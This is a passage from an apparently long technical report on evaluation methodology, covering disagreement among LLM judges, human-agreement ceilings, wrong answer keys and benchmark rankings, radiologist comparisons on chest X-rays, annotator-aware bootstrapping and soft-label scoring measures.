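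Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Fourteen of the 100 had a faulty problem or reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it marked (3 + √93)/6 wrong, although the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6, is the same number.

The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only about one point, or 44 answers, though the judges disagreed on 338. GPT-5 mini must therefore have passed about 191 answers that Omni-Judge failed, and failed about 147 that Omni-Judge passed. If Omni-Judge was wrong at about the same rate in both groups, it passed more than 100 wrong answers and failed even more correct ones. Most of these errors would then have cancelled out in GPT-5's total, though they evidently did not in Gemini's.

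The audit doesn't give GPT-5 mini's overall error rate, because nobody checked the answers on which the judges agreed. It also covered only GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 mini comes from the same company as GPT-5 but shows no obvious bias towards it, since GPT-5 ranks one place lower when GPT-5 mini is the judge than when Omni-Judge is.

A more capable judge can still be wrong if it follows a bad reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2), since 17 divides 85. GPT-5's answer described all of them. GPT-5 mini, as the judge, identified the additional pairs but marked the answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge marked the answer correct, but for the bad reason that it included the four listed pairs.

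Neither judge reliably recognised unanswerable problems. For 28 of the problems that had been set aside, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed a missing figure or other information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, because a request for a diagram doesn't match a numerical reference answer.

### Checking a judge against people

When automated graders disagree about an equation, mathematicians can prove which one is right. For conversation or medical advice, evaluators usually collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs and measure how often the grader agrees with them. The agreement rate depends on which human verdicts they use.

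In UPHELD, judges matched the most common human label more often when the five annotators agreed with each other. A judge using a five-point scale matched that label on 34% of turns where only two annotators chose it, 38% where three or four did, and 63% where all five did. For a yes-or-no judge, the corresponding figures were 75.5%, 80% and 93%. An evaluator who tested the yes-or-no judge only on unanimous cases would report 93% and might wrongly expect the same on disputed ones.

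On disputed turns, another person would often miss the winning label too, so low agreement there doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. Unanimous turns are a better test. A judge that misses 37% of the labels that five people agreed on is probably making many mistakes of its own, although five people can share a misreading.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, compared one model judge with four expert planners. The judge's kappa was 0.54 against the experts' majority verdict, but averaged 0.40 against individual experts. The first figure excludes 26 of the 190 items because the experts split two against two on them. The fairest comparison holds out each expert in turn and uses the majority of the other three as the reference. On this test the judge averaged 0.46 and the held-out expert 0.52, so the judge did slightly worse than the held-out expert.

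HealthBench uses *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", to measure how well its grader, GPT-4.1, matches the physicians' verdicts. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, means that it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

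Two graders can pass this test almost equally well and still give very different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as its HealthBench grader. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Its score for the model gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard subset. The two graders marked different runs of the model, so some of the gap could come from the responses. But the grader is the likelier cause, because the *MeditronFO* run used low reasoning effort and still scored above OpenAI's high-effort run. The difference also varied between types of criterion, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the scores comparable.

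When an automated grader and a person disagree, the person is sometimes wrong. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on whether a cited passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of cases when the assessors worked unaided, and on 72% of cases on other topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. A second person re-judged a sample of the disagreements and, in the unaided cases, agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31% of the time.

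Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. But the first assessors tended to be strict, while the second person chose "full support" for half of the sample, so some of the difference may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Only one person re-judged the sample, so it is unclear how much.

### Three targets and three ceilings

Many researchers treat the level of agreement between people as a limit on how well a model can perform. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) set out to support the hypothesis that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, and Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement sets a "structural ceiling". Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue against the idea in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.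 Whether there is a ceiling depends on what the model's answers have to match.

Take again a two-label task on which annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Suppose a model is always right.

| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two annotators with each other | 58% |
| The model with one annotator | 70% |
| The model with the majority vote of five annotators | 84% |
| The model with the right answers | 100% |

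Two annotators agree when both are right (0.7²) or both are wrong (0.3²), which gives 58%. The model exceeds this figure in every comparison.

Matching a randomly chosen annotator does have a ceiling, though it is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the lowest possible error rate on item i as

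e_i* = 1 − max_y p_i(y)

where p_i(y) is the probability that a random annotator gives the answer y. The best a model can do is always to give the most common answer, so its ceiling over a whole test set is the average *majority share*, the fraction of annotators who choose each item's most common answer. If annotators split 60–40 over the parcel email, the ceiling for that item is 60%, but two random annotators agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). People fall short of the ceiling because some of them hold minority views. This could explain how Gemma matched physicians better than they matched each other.

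Even this ceiling does not apply if one person or team labelled the whole test set, because a model can learn their labelling habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports such a case for TUAB, a set of brain recordings that one team had labelled as normal or abnormal. The models agreed with those labels more often than experts usually agree with each other.

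A model can match a panel's majority vote more often than it can match individual members, and its maximum score depends on how predictable the vote is. With a 60–40 split on the parcel email, a model that always answers "late delivery" would match a majority vote of 25 people about 85% of the time. *MA-Bench* states that the experts' agreement with each other, an average kappa of 0.43, limits how well anyone can validate a judge against them, but its own judge reached 0.54 against the majority.

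A model can be right more often than people agree with each other. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against aggregated human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. This holds in the example above, where a perfect model scores 84%. But a model that copied the panel's majority on every item would score 100% while being right only 84% of the time. The bound therefore fails for a model that shares the annotators' mistakes, as models that learn from human text and labels may well do. An indeterminate item has no single right answer to measure against, so only the first two comparisons make sense for it.

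The ceilings that do exist are hard to estimate from a few labels per item. If a population splits 60 to 40 on an item, three random annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time. Their average majority share will be 76%, so a ceiling calculated from their votes will be much too high. Annotators' mistakes lower the apparent ceiling, because they look like real differences of opinion.

Inoshita tested several estimators of the minimum error any model could achieve on GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per comment. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. The estimated share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103% across the unconstrained estimates. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that this share is at least about a third. It is unclear from these data whether the classifier had reached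 the minimum error.

Expressing a judge's score as a percentage of human agreement can also make a mediocre judge look excellent. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) reports each model's correlation with the average rating of four people as a percentage of the "human ceiling", the level of agreement among those people. If that ceiling is the average correlation between pairs of raters, the comparison favours the model, because an average of four ratings contains less random error than a single rating.

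Suppose any two raters correlate at 0.4 and their errors are independent. A model that correlates at 0.4 with the four-person average would be at 100% of the ceiling. A fifth rater, as reliable as the others, would correlate at 0.54 with that average, and a judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate at 0.85. The less reliable the raters are, the easier it is for a model to reach 100% of this kind of ceiling.

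### Judges that read a behaviour specification

Some evaluations ask a model judge whether a response complies with a long document about how models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three judges one such document, the complete OpenAI Model Spec. Each judge assessed 5,000 responses by OpenAI models to requests that force a choice between two values. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

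Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the document. In one case, a parent asked a model for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, which it supplied. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude judged it non-compliant because it deliberately left out well-established science. The document requires factual accuracy, but the judges differed over whether an omission can violate that requirement.

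Claude was the strictest judge overall, though not in every case. When a user asked how a bank calculates lending risk, Claude accepted a simplified educational example, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Adjusting for each judge's general strictness would therefore not remove all of the disagreement.

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts had a large effect on the results. In the scenarios where five OpenAI models differed most in behavior, the judges' majority vote faulted all five in 9.7% of cases. When one judge's objection was enough to fault a response, this rose to 49.4%. The requests were deliberately difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

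*SpecEval* (2025) found that some judges were consistently stricter than others when checking models against their developers' specifications. Two judges' scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 also gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs on their own company's specification.

People can disagree on the same cases as model judges. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), a study of how models retell real events, three of the researchers relabelled 50 cases on which model judges had split. The researchers were unanimous in four in ten of the cases where the judges had disagreed over whether a distortion occurred, but in only one in ten of those where the judges had disagreed over whether a change was legitimate. One researcher considered almost all of the 18 changes in this second group legitimate, while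 another considered most of them distortions. Three people and 18 cases are a small sample, but the result suggests that a better judge model wouldn't settle such cases, because the criterion doesn't define where storytelling becomes distortion.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often can't write a more precise criterion until they have graded some outputs. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They observed it while studying EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and build automated graders that match their preferences. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so it is doubtful that anyone could have written them all beforehand.

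This could easily happen at the shop. Its manager might decide in advance that an output must name exactly one complaint, and fail the first few that name two. Then a model answers "late delivery of broken goods". The manager realises that this is more useful to the staff than either complaint alone, and starts accepting such answers. A judge that still uses the original rubric will now disagree with the manager, even though it applies the rubric correctly. The manager's early verdicts also conflict with the later ones, so a validation set that contains both will make even a consistent judge look unreliable.

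Setting a rubric before anyone has seen the outputs helps prevent bias, and revising it later gives up some of that protection. If the manager has read only one model's answers, the new rule may suit that model's style and penalise another's. The manager can reduce this risk by settling the criteria on a trial batch that includes answers from every model, then applying the final version to new emails. If the shop wants to keep earlier answers in its results, it needs to regrade them under the new rule.

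## How unreliable references change scores and rankings

Even with a perfect grader, errors in the shop's stored answers would still affect its scores. A score that is ten points too low is a serious problem if the shop needs to know how many emails will go to the wrong department, but the same errors may do no harm if it only wants to know which of two models is better.

### Wrong keys that are independent of the model

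Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly, and *e* the share of items with a wrong key. A correct answer earns a point only if the key is right. A wrong answer earns a point only if the key is wrong in the same way, and *c* is the chance of that coincidence. If the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the key is, its expected score is

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec

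Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong, and two models have true accuracies of 95% and 85%. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so a model's wrong answer always matches a wrong key, and c is 1. The first model scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, and the second scores 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. The better model loses 13.5 points and the worse one loses 10.5, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

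If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, and a model's wrong answer matches a wrong key with probability c, the measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e(1 + c). With two options, c is 1, so the factor is 1 − 2e. With more options, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong key, so the gap shrinks less.

| Type of question | c | Model with 95% true accuracy | Model with 85% true accuracy | Gap |
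| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options | 1 | 81.5% | 74.5% | 7.0 |
| Four options, mistakes spread evenly | 1/3 | 81.0% | 73.0% | 8.0 |
| Free answers, no shared mistakes | 0 | 80.75% | 72.25% | 8.5 |

Annotators and models often fall for the same traps, so in a real four-option test c is probably higher than a third.

On these assumptions, the better model is still expected to come first unless more than half the keys of a two-option test are wrong, but wrong keys make it harder to identify. On the yes-or-no test, an evaluator would need about twice as many items to detect the 7-point gap as reliably as the original 10-point gap.

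### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

The formula fails if a model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose a test has 100 items, 15 of them with wrong keys. Model A is right on 95 items, including all 15 with wrong keys, so it loses those 15 points and scores 80. Model B is right on only 85 items, but on 12 of the 15 with wrong keys it makes the same mistake as the annotators. It is right on the other three and loses those points, which leaves 82 points for correct answers. The 12 matching mistakes bring its score to 94, so it ranks 14 points above Model A despite being less accurate.

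Discarding the 15 faulty items doesn't restore the right order, because B still leads on the remaining 85, with 82 correct answers to A's 80. A's advantage comes entirely from the items that the annotators got wrong, so it appears only if someone corrects the keys.

The example is extreme, but any model that shares the annotators' errors gains points on the items where a more accurate model loses them.

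A milder version occurs in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. If the test set has the same error rate, a model with the highest published score, 98.8%, must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

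Larson and Leach were able to correct the category of 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages. The stronger model they tested, LayoutLMv3, was trained on the original labels and had learned more of the errors than a much simpler classifier that uses only the words on the page. On these pages, LayoutLMv3 gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%, compared with 56.8% and 34.6% for the simpler classifier.

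Models have at least two ways to learn these errors. Almost half of the relabelled pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can recall the wrong label. Most pages also carry an identification code from the litigation. The code reflects where the page sat in the archive, so it helps predict the page's original label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on the pages whose category was unknown, mixed or uncertain, and 2.2 to 3.6 on the rest.

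Correcting the test changed the order of some models. LayoutLMv3 originally led a classifier that combines word counts with image features by 1.7 points, 94.8% to 93.1%. Leaving out every page with a faulty or uncertain label cut this lead to 0.4 points. Putting back the 1,166 pages with their corrected labels gave the simpler classifier a 0.2-point lead, 94.8% to 94.6%.

Models not trained on RVL-CDIP gained 2.9 to 6.4 points on the corrected test. Those trained on the original labels gained at most 2.2 points, and the two that had scored highest lost a little. The original test therefore favours models trained on RVL-CDIP, partly because they have learned to reproduce its mistakes.

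### Expected scores when annotators disagree

An indeterminate item has no correct key to restore, so true accuracy isn't defined for it. We can still ask how well a competent person would score against the stored majority answer. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, assume that an expert follows the odds of the crowd. If a share *p* of the panel chose the majority answer, another expert chooses it with probability p:

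expected accuracy = p

On emails like the parcel one, where the annotators split three to two, an expert should therefore match the reference 60% of the time. The chance that the expert matches the reference on at least 80 out of 100 such emails is less than one in 50,000.

On items with two options, a coin flip matches the reference half the time. The expert scores 50 points higher than the coin flip on unanimous items but only 10 points higher on items with a three-to-two split. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, as it would on a yes-or-no test where 40% of the reference answers are wrong.

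F1 can fall much further than accuracy when one class is rare. Let *m* be the share of items whose majority answer is "yes". The expert correctly says "yes" on a share mp of all items and differs from the reference on a share 1 − p, which gives

expected F1 = 2mp ÷ (2mp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half the items are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. Expected accuracy is 90% in all three cases. In the last case, if ten of 1,000 scans are positive, the expert finds nine of them but also raises 99 false alarms.

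That figure is unrealistically low for many rare diseases because it assumes that experts disagree as often about healthy scans as about diseased ones. Elangovan and colleagues also give a version of the formula that sets p and m separately for each level of agreement and adds up the results.

### Radiologists and models on 500 chest X-rays

Testing these predictions requires judgments from people who had no part in making the reference, and few datasets include them. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, does. Five radiologists independently judged 500 images for nine conditions, and their majority vote is the reference. Three other radiologists judged the same images. Elangovan and colleagues compared these three with four models, and sorted the images by how the reference panel had voted.

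The table gives the average accuracy of the three radiologists, followed by that of Gemini 3, for three of the conditions.

| Condition | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 67% / 62% | 90% / 77% | 98% / 72% | 93% / 72% |
| Lung opacity | 62% / 59% | 83% / 82% | 96% / 89% | 86% / 81% |
| Enlarged heart | 66% / 63% | 79% / 72% | 98% / 91% | 81% / 75% |

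For support devices, the radiologists led the models by 26 points on images where the panel was unanimous and by five on images where it split three to two. On the three-to-two images, the F1 gap between radiologists and models was close to zero when averaged over all models and conditions. An evaluator who had only those images might conclude that the models read X-rays about as well as radiologists.

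Combining all the images can also hide a gap. For an enlarged heart, the F1 over all 500 images was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. On the 162 images with a unanimous verdict, it was 0.70 and 0.35, but only about six of those images were positive, so the F1 gap depends on very few cases. The accuracy gap on the same images was seven points. The result for support devices is much stronger evidence, because 345 images had a unanimous verdict and almost half of those were positive.

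Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each majority share when even experts score poorly overall. For each group, the evaluator should also report the number of items, the number of annotators per item and the share of positives. This shows whether a model that appears to match the experts still does so on the items where experts agree.

The groups are only approximate when the panel is small, since five radiologists will sometimes agree on an image that radiologists as a whole disagree about. Scores on the unanimous group are also a poor guide to how a model performs on contested cases, which may matter most to a buyer.

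A large enough set of items with split votes can still help rank models. On the inference dataset MNLI, four models scored between 69% and 89% on 5,759 unanimous items. On 1,599 items with a three-to-two split, they scored between 50% and 61% and ranked in the same order. The X-ray comparison had far fewer split images. On those, the older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3, although it was worse on the unanimous images.

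### Do experts follow the crowd's odds?

The X-ray results support this assumption quite well for radiologists. Averaged over the nine conditions, the three extra radiologists matched the reference 63% of the time where the panel split three to two (a majority share of 60%), about 82% where it split four to one (80%), and 95% where it was unanimous (100%).

If instead every image were equally hard, and each radiologist were right 70% of the time and erred independently, a split vote would be mostly due to chance.

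| Panel's vote | Majority share | Actual radiologists | Another radiologist who is right 70% of the time | Someone who is always right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 60% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 82% | 67% | 93% |
| Unanimous | 100% | 95% | 69% | 99% |

Under that assumption, another radiologist would match a unanimous panel only 69% of the time. No single level of accuracy, 70% or otherwise, can produce both the 63% and the 95% in the data. Radiologists disagree more on some images than on others, and the panel's vote is a reasonable guide to which ones.

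The last column shows where the assumption fails. If an image has a right answer, someone who knows more than the panel will match its majority more often than the majority share predicts. Elangovan and colleagues state that a three-to-two split implies an expected accuracy of 60% for people and machines alike. That is true of another member of the same crowd, but it needn't be true of a model. Gemini 3 may be an exception in their own results. On 76 images where the panel split three to two over edema (fluid in the lungs), it matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the radiologists. But there were 36 combinations of model and condition, so one result like this could be luck.

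The F1 predictions have weaker support than the accuracy predictions because they depend more on the majority share assumed for unanimous images. Elangovan and colleagues used 0.97. With a share of exactly 1, the predicted scores would be perfect. The choice hardly affects predicted accuracy, but it greatly affects predicted F1 for rare conditions. For an enlarged heart on the unanimous images, a share of 0.97 gives an expected F1 of 0.71, close to the radiologists' 0.70, while a share of 0.99 would give 0.88.

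The study's other datasets can't be used to test the assumption. For the mammograms and inference items, the "human" score came from drawing labels at random from the reference panel's own votes, so it matches the majority share by construction.

### Error bars that include the annotators

Evaluators often report a score with a margin of error. For a score *s* on N items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s) ÷ N), and a 95% interval extends about twice that on either side of the score. A model that scores 84% on 1,000 emails has an interval of about ±2.3 points. This interval reflects how much the score might change with a different sample of emails, but not with different annotators, because the calculation treats the reference answers as fixed.

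Significance tests and confidence intervals often leave out uncertainty in the reference labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) notes that earlier work on significance tests for AI systems assumes one correct label per item. Even Bonagiri and colleagues, whose evaluation method is designed for disagreement between annotators, compute their confidence intervals by resampling only items. They test the effect of removing annotators in a separate analysis.

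The missing uncertainty can be much larger than the reported uncertainty. Suppose that 200 of the shop's 1,000 emails complain of both lateness and damage. Three of its five annotators always put lateness first and the other two always put damage first, so the reference for all 200 is "late delivery". One model answers "late delivery" on all 200 and matches the reference on 640 of the other 800, for a score of 84%. A second model answers "damaged goods" on the 200 and matches the reference on 700 of the other 800, for a score of 70%.

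If the shop had hired one more annotator who puts damage first and one fewer who puts lateness first, all 200 references would be different. The first model would score 64% and the second 90%. Ordinary error bars of two or three points don't account for this. Adding more emails of the same kind would narrow the error bars without reducing the uncertainty from the choice of annotators.

The *bootstrap*, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can include both sources. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a version for datasets in which every annotator labelled every item. Applied to the shop's comparison, it works like this:

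1. Draw 1,000 emails at random from the 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw five annotators from the five in the same way, and use the same draw for every email.
3. Take the majority vote of the drawn annotators as the new reference for each drawn email.
4. Score both models against the new references and record the scores and which model leads.
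5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of a model's scores is its interval.

In about 32% of the draws, most of the drawn annotators put damage first. The first model's interval then runs from roughly 62% to 86%, and the model leads in only about two-thirds of the draws. The shop would learn that the result depends on which complaint should come first, which it hasn't decided.

Step 2 needs to keep each annotator's labels together. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) describes an alternative that resamples the ratings separately within each item. On word-similarity judgements with 13 ratings per item, it gave a reliability of 0.943, close to the 0.940 from an empirical comparison. But it wouldn't reveal the shop's problem, because each draw would change the reference on about a third of the 200 emails, and never on all of them together. The first model's score would therefore stay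 near 78%. Separate resampling suits datasets in which different people labelled different items, as long as annotators don't have strong consistent preferences.

Resampling can't make up for a very small panel. *k-Rater Reliability* states that the bootstrap typically works well with about 20 or more observations, and a panel of five annotators falls far short of that. Resampling also can't detect an error that all the annotators share, since every draw reproduces it. Neither method works for a benchmark that stores only its final reference answers.

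### Do rankings survive better references?

A benchmark's ranking may be right even if its scores are wrong, but two recent corrections of faulty benchmarks had very different results.

ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that one model repeatedly failed to classify. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) matched about half the set to a version of ImageNet that people had relabelled, and found that 32% of the matched images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo then rescored 103 classifiers on the images that contained at least one recognised object, accepting only the labels from the relabelled version as correct.

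The ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.93 between the old and new order. If there are no ties, this means about 96% of model pairs kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked correct.

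The result was much worse for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into SQL database queries. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the items in one official subset, counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. They then corrected a random sample of 100 examples from the larger development set and reran 16 agents. Some agents moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first.

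The rank correlation between the agents' results on the original and corrected versions of the 100 examples was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 16 agents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The choice of examples probably isn't the main cause of the low correlation, because before correction the ranking on these 100 had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534.

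One likely reason that only one of the rankings stayed stable is that the errors behind it affected the systems more evenly. Errors can favor some systems over others. For example, a BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The question's hint wrongly equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten, and the reference query makes the same mistake. An agent that follows the hint passes, but one that takes the question literally may fail. Developers also use this set for local testing and error analysis, so some agents may have adapted to its mistakes more than others. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

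There is also some evidence from ImageNet-Hard that label errors affect some models more than others. Guo tested 22 models that had learned from images paired with text, without training them on ImageNet's labels. Before correction, they scored 12.5 points below what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. After correction, the shortfall was 8.4 points. A ranking can therefore be stable overall but still unfair to one kind of model.

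Agreement between annotators also affects how stable rankings are. Bonagiri and colleagues measure stability by removing annotators at random, ranking the systems again and averaging Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings. In MT-Bench, where people compared answers from six models, the annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and majority vote gave the least stable rankings of the three methods tested. In ConvAbuse, a dataset of abusive conversations with chatbots, annotators were unanimous on 78.4% of responses and the ranking never changed. However, ConvAbuse has only two systems, so only one pair could swap.

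Their simulations suggest that rankings can be much more robust than scores. Even with up to 40% of annotators answering adversarially, majority vote put the systems in the right order more than 98.8% of the time, although its scores became much less accurate. Rankings were less robust when the simulated systems were close in quality. One-vote margins can likewise change a ranking only when scores are close, since one changed reference can't reverse a ten-point lead on a large test.

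Correcting references can't reverse a lead that is more than twice the share of references that change. Each change can at most turn the leader's answer from right to wrong and the other model's from wrong to right, which narrows the lead by two items. If 3% of references change, a lead of more than 6 percentage points will survive. Items on which both models gave the same answer don't count towards the 3%, because a new reference affects both scores equally.

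The bound is conservative, so many smaller leads will also survive, as most did on ImageNet-Hard. But leads at the top of a leaderboard are often far too small to be safe. In the personal-data benchmark, one annotator's lead of 2.83 points disappeared when experts supplied the reference. On RVL-CDIP, the base versions of LayoutLM improved by 0.82 points from the first generation to the second and by 0.19 from the second to the third. Larson and Leach's corrections changed about 3% of the test labels, which in principle could reverse either improvement even if it were several times larger.

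## Scoring without a single right answer

The parcel email has two defensible answers, but the test set stores only one, so correcting the key can't solve the problem. An evaluator who wants to keep both answers has to change what the test set stores and how to score outputs. The available methods give very different scores to a model that answers "damaged goods", which two of the shop's five annotators chose.

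| Scoring method | What the test set stores | "Damaged goods" | "Late delivery" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reference answer | "Late delivery" | 0 | 1 |
| Set of acceptable answers | Both answers | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label, by distance (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 60% lateness, 40% damage | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each annotator's answer, by error rate | Five separate answers | 60% | 40% |
| Expected credit | Annotators' verdicts on the output | 0.30 | 0.70 |

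The last row assumes that each annotator is right 70% of the time and rejects any answer other than their own, and that right and wrong outputs are equally common.

### Sets of acceptable answers

The smallest change is to store every answer the shop would accept and pass any output that matches one of them. Basile and colleagues point out that evaluators of machine translation and summarisation have long had this option, since standard measures such as BLEU and ROUGE can compare an output with several reference texts.

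Someone still has to decide which answers belong in the set. If the shop accepts any answer with at least two votes, lateness and damage both qualify. But if one in five competent readers holds a certain view, a panel of five will give it fewer than two votes 74% of the time, so this rule will usually exclude it. Accepting answers with a single vote would include more of these views, but it would also include every answer that a panel member clicked by mistake.

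Sets also make guessing easier. If the shop has three possible labels and accepts two, a random guess passes two times in three. And because all the answers in a set count equally, a model that follows the majority gets the same score as one that always picks the least popular acceptable answer.

### Comparing two distributions

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each answer, so the model has to supply shares too. An evaluator can take them from the model's probabilities, calculate them from repeated samples of its answer, or ask the model how many annotators would choose each option, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did with GPT-5.6 Terra.

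If p_k is the share of annotators who chose answer k and q_k is the model's share for it, two common measures are

Manhattan distance = Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

cross-entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

For the parcel email, p is 0.6 for lateness and 0.4 for damage. A model that gives each answer 50% has a distance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model that gives exactly 60% and 40% has a distance of 0 and a cross-entropy of 0.67. Cross-entropy can't fall to zero on a divided item, so even a perfect model gets a worse average on a dataset with more disagreement.

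A model that gives "damaged goods" a probability of 1 has a distance of 1.2, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives lateness a probability of zero. Evaluators avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny constant, but the score then depends on the constant. Changing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the model's score from 8.3 to 16.6. Bazaid and Zubiaga decided against cross-entropy as a main measure for this reason. Their language models answered in whole votes and often predicted 0% or 100%.

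The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, competitions on datasets that keep every annotator's label, have also moved towards soft-label scoring. The 2021 edition used F1 for the single best label and cross-entropy for the soft label. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the overview of the second edition, reports cross-entropy as its main measure. One team scored 11.6 on a dataset where several others scored between 0.48 and 0.60. The high score probably comes more from a few near-zero probabilities than from predictions that were twenty times worse overall. The organisers ordered teams by their average rank across datasets, which limits the effect of one such score.

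The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and *Wasserstein distance* for ordered scales. Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every annotator gives a text 1 on a five-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on 2 is at a Wasserstein distance of 1, and one that puts it all on 5 is at a distance of 4. Both are at a Manhattan distance of 2, although the first prediction is much closer.

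Manhattan distance has its own weakness when panels are small, because it can reward false certainty. Suppose one person in ten would call a certain comment sexist, and three annotators label it. In about 73% of such panels, nobody will call it sexist. A model that predicts 0% therefore scores better, with an average distance of 0.20 from the panel's shares, than a model that predicts the true 10%, which has an average distance of 0.29. Cross-entropy ranks these two models correctly, but neither measure is safe in every setting.

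The choice of measure can also change which system ranks first. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) compared a support vector machine, a simple classifier, with two versions of the neural language model BERT. The support vector machine had the best F1 on three of four datasets, but one of the BERT models had the best cross-entropy on all four. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a similar case from EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in tweets. The team that ranked first when scored against majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th when scored against the distribution of labels.

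Bazaid and Zubiaga's own experiments suggest that a model can improve its average soft score by hedging more often, without learning where people disagree. They trained MARBERT, an Arabic language model, once on majority labels and once on the share of annotators who chose each label. Training on shares lowered the average Manhattan distance from 0.516 to 0.471 on comments from all three dialects. Predicting the same share for every comment gave 0.745. But the gain from training on shares came from contested comments, and the fit to unanimous ones got worse. The models also couldn't reliably identify which comments were contested.

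### Predicting each annotator's answer

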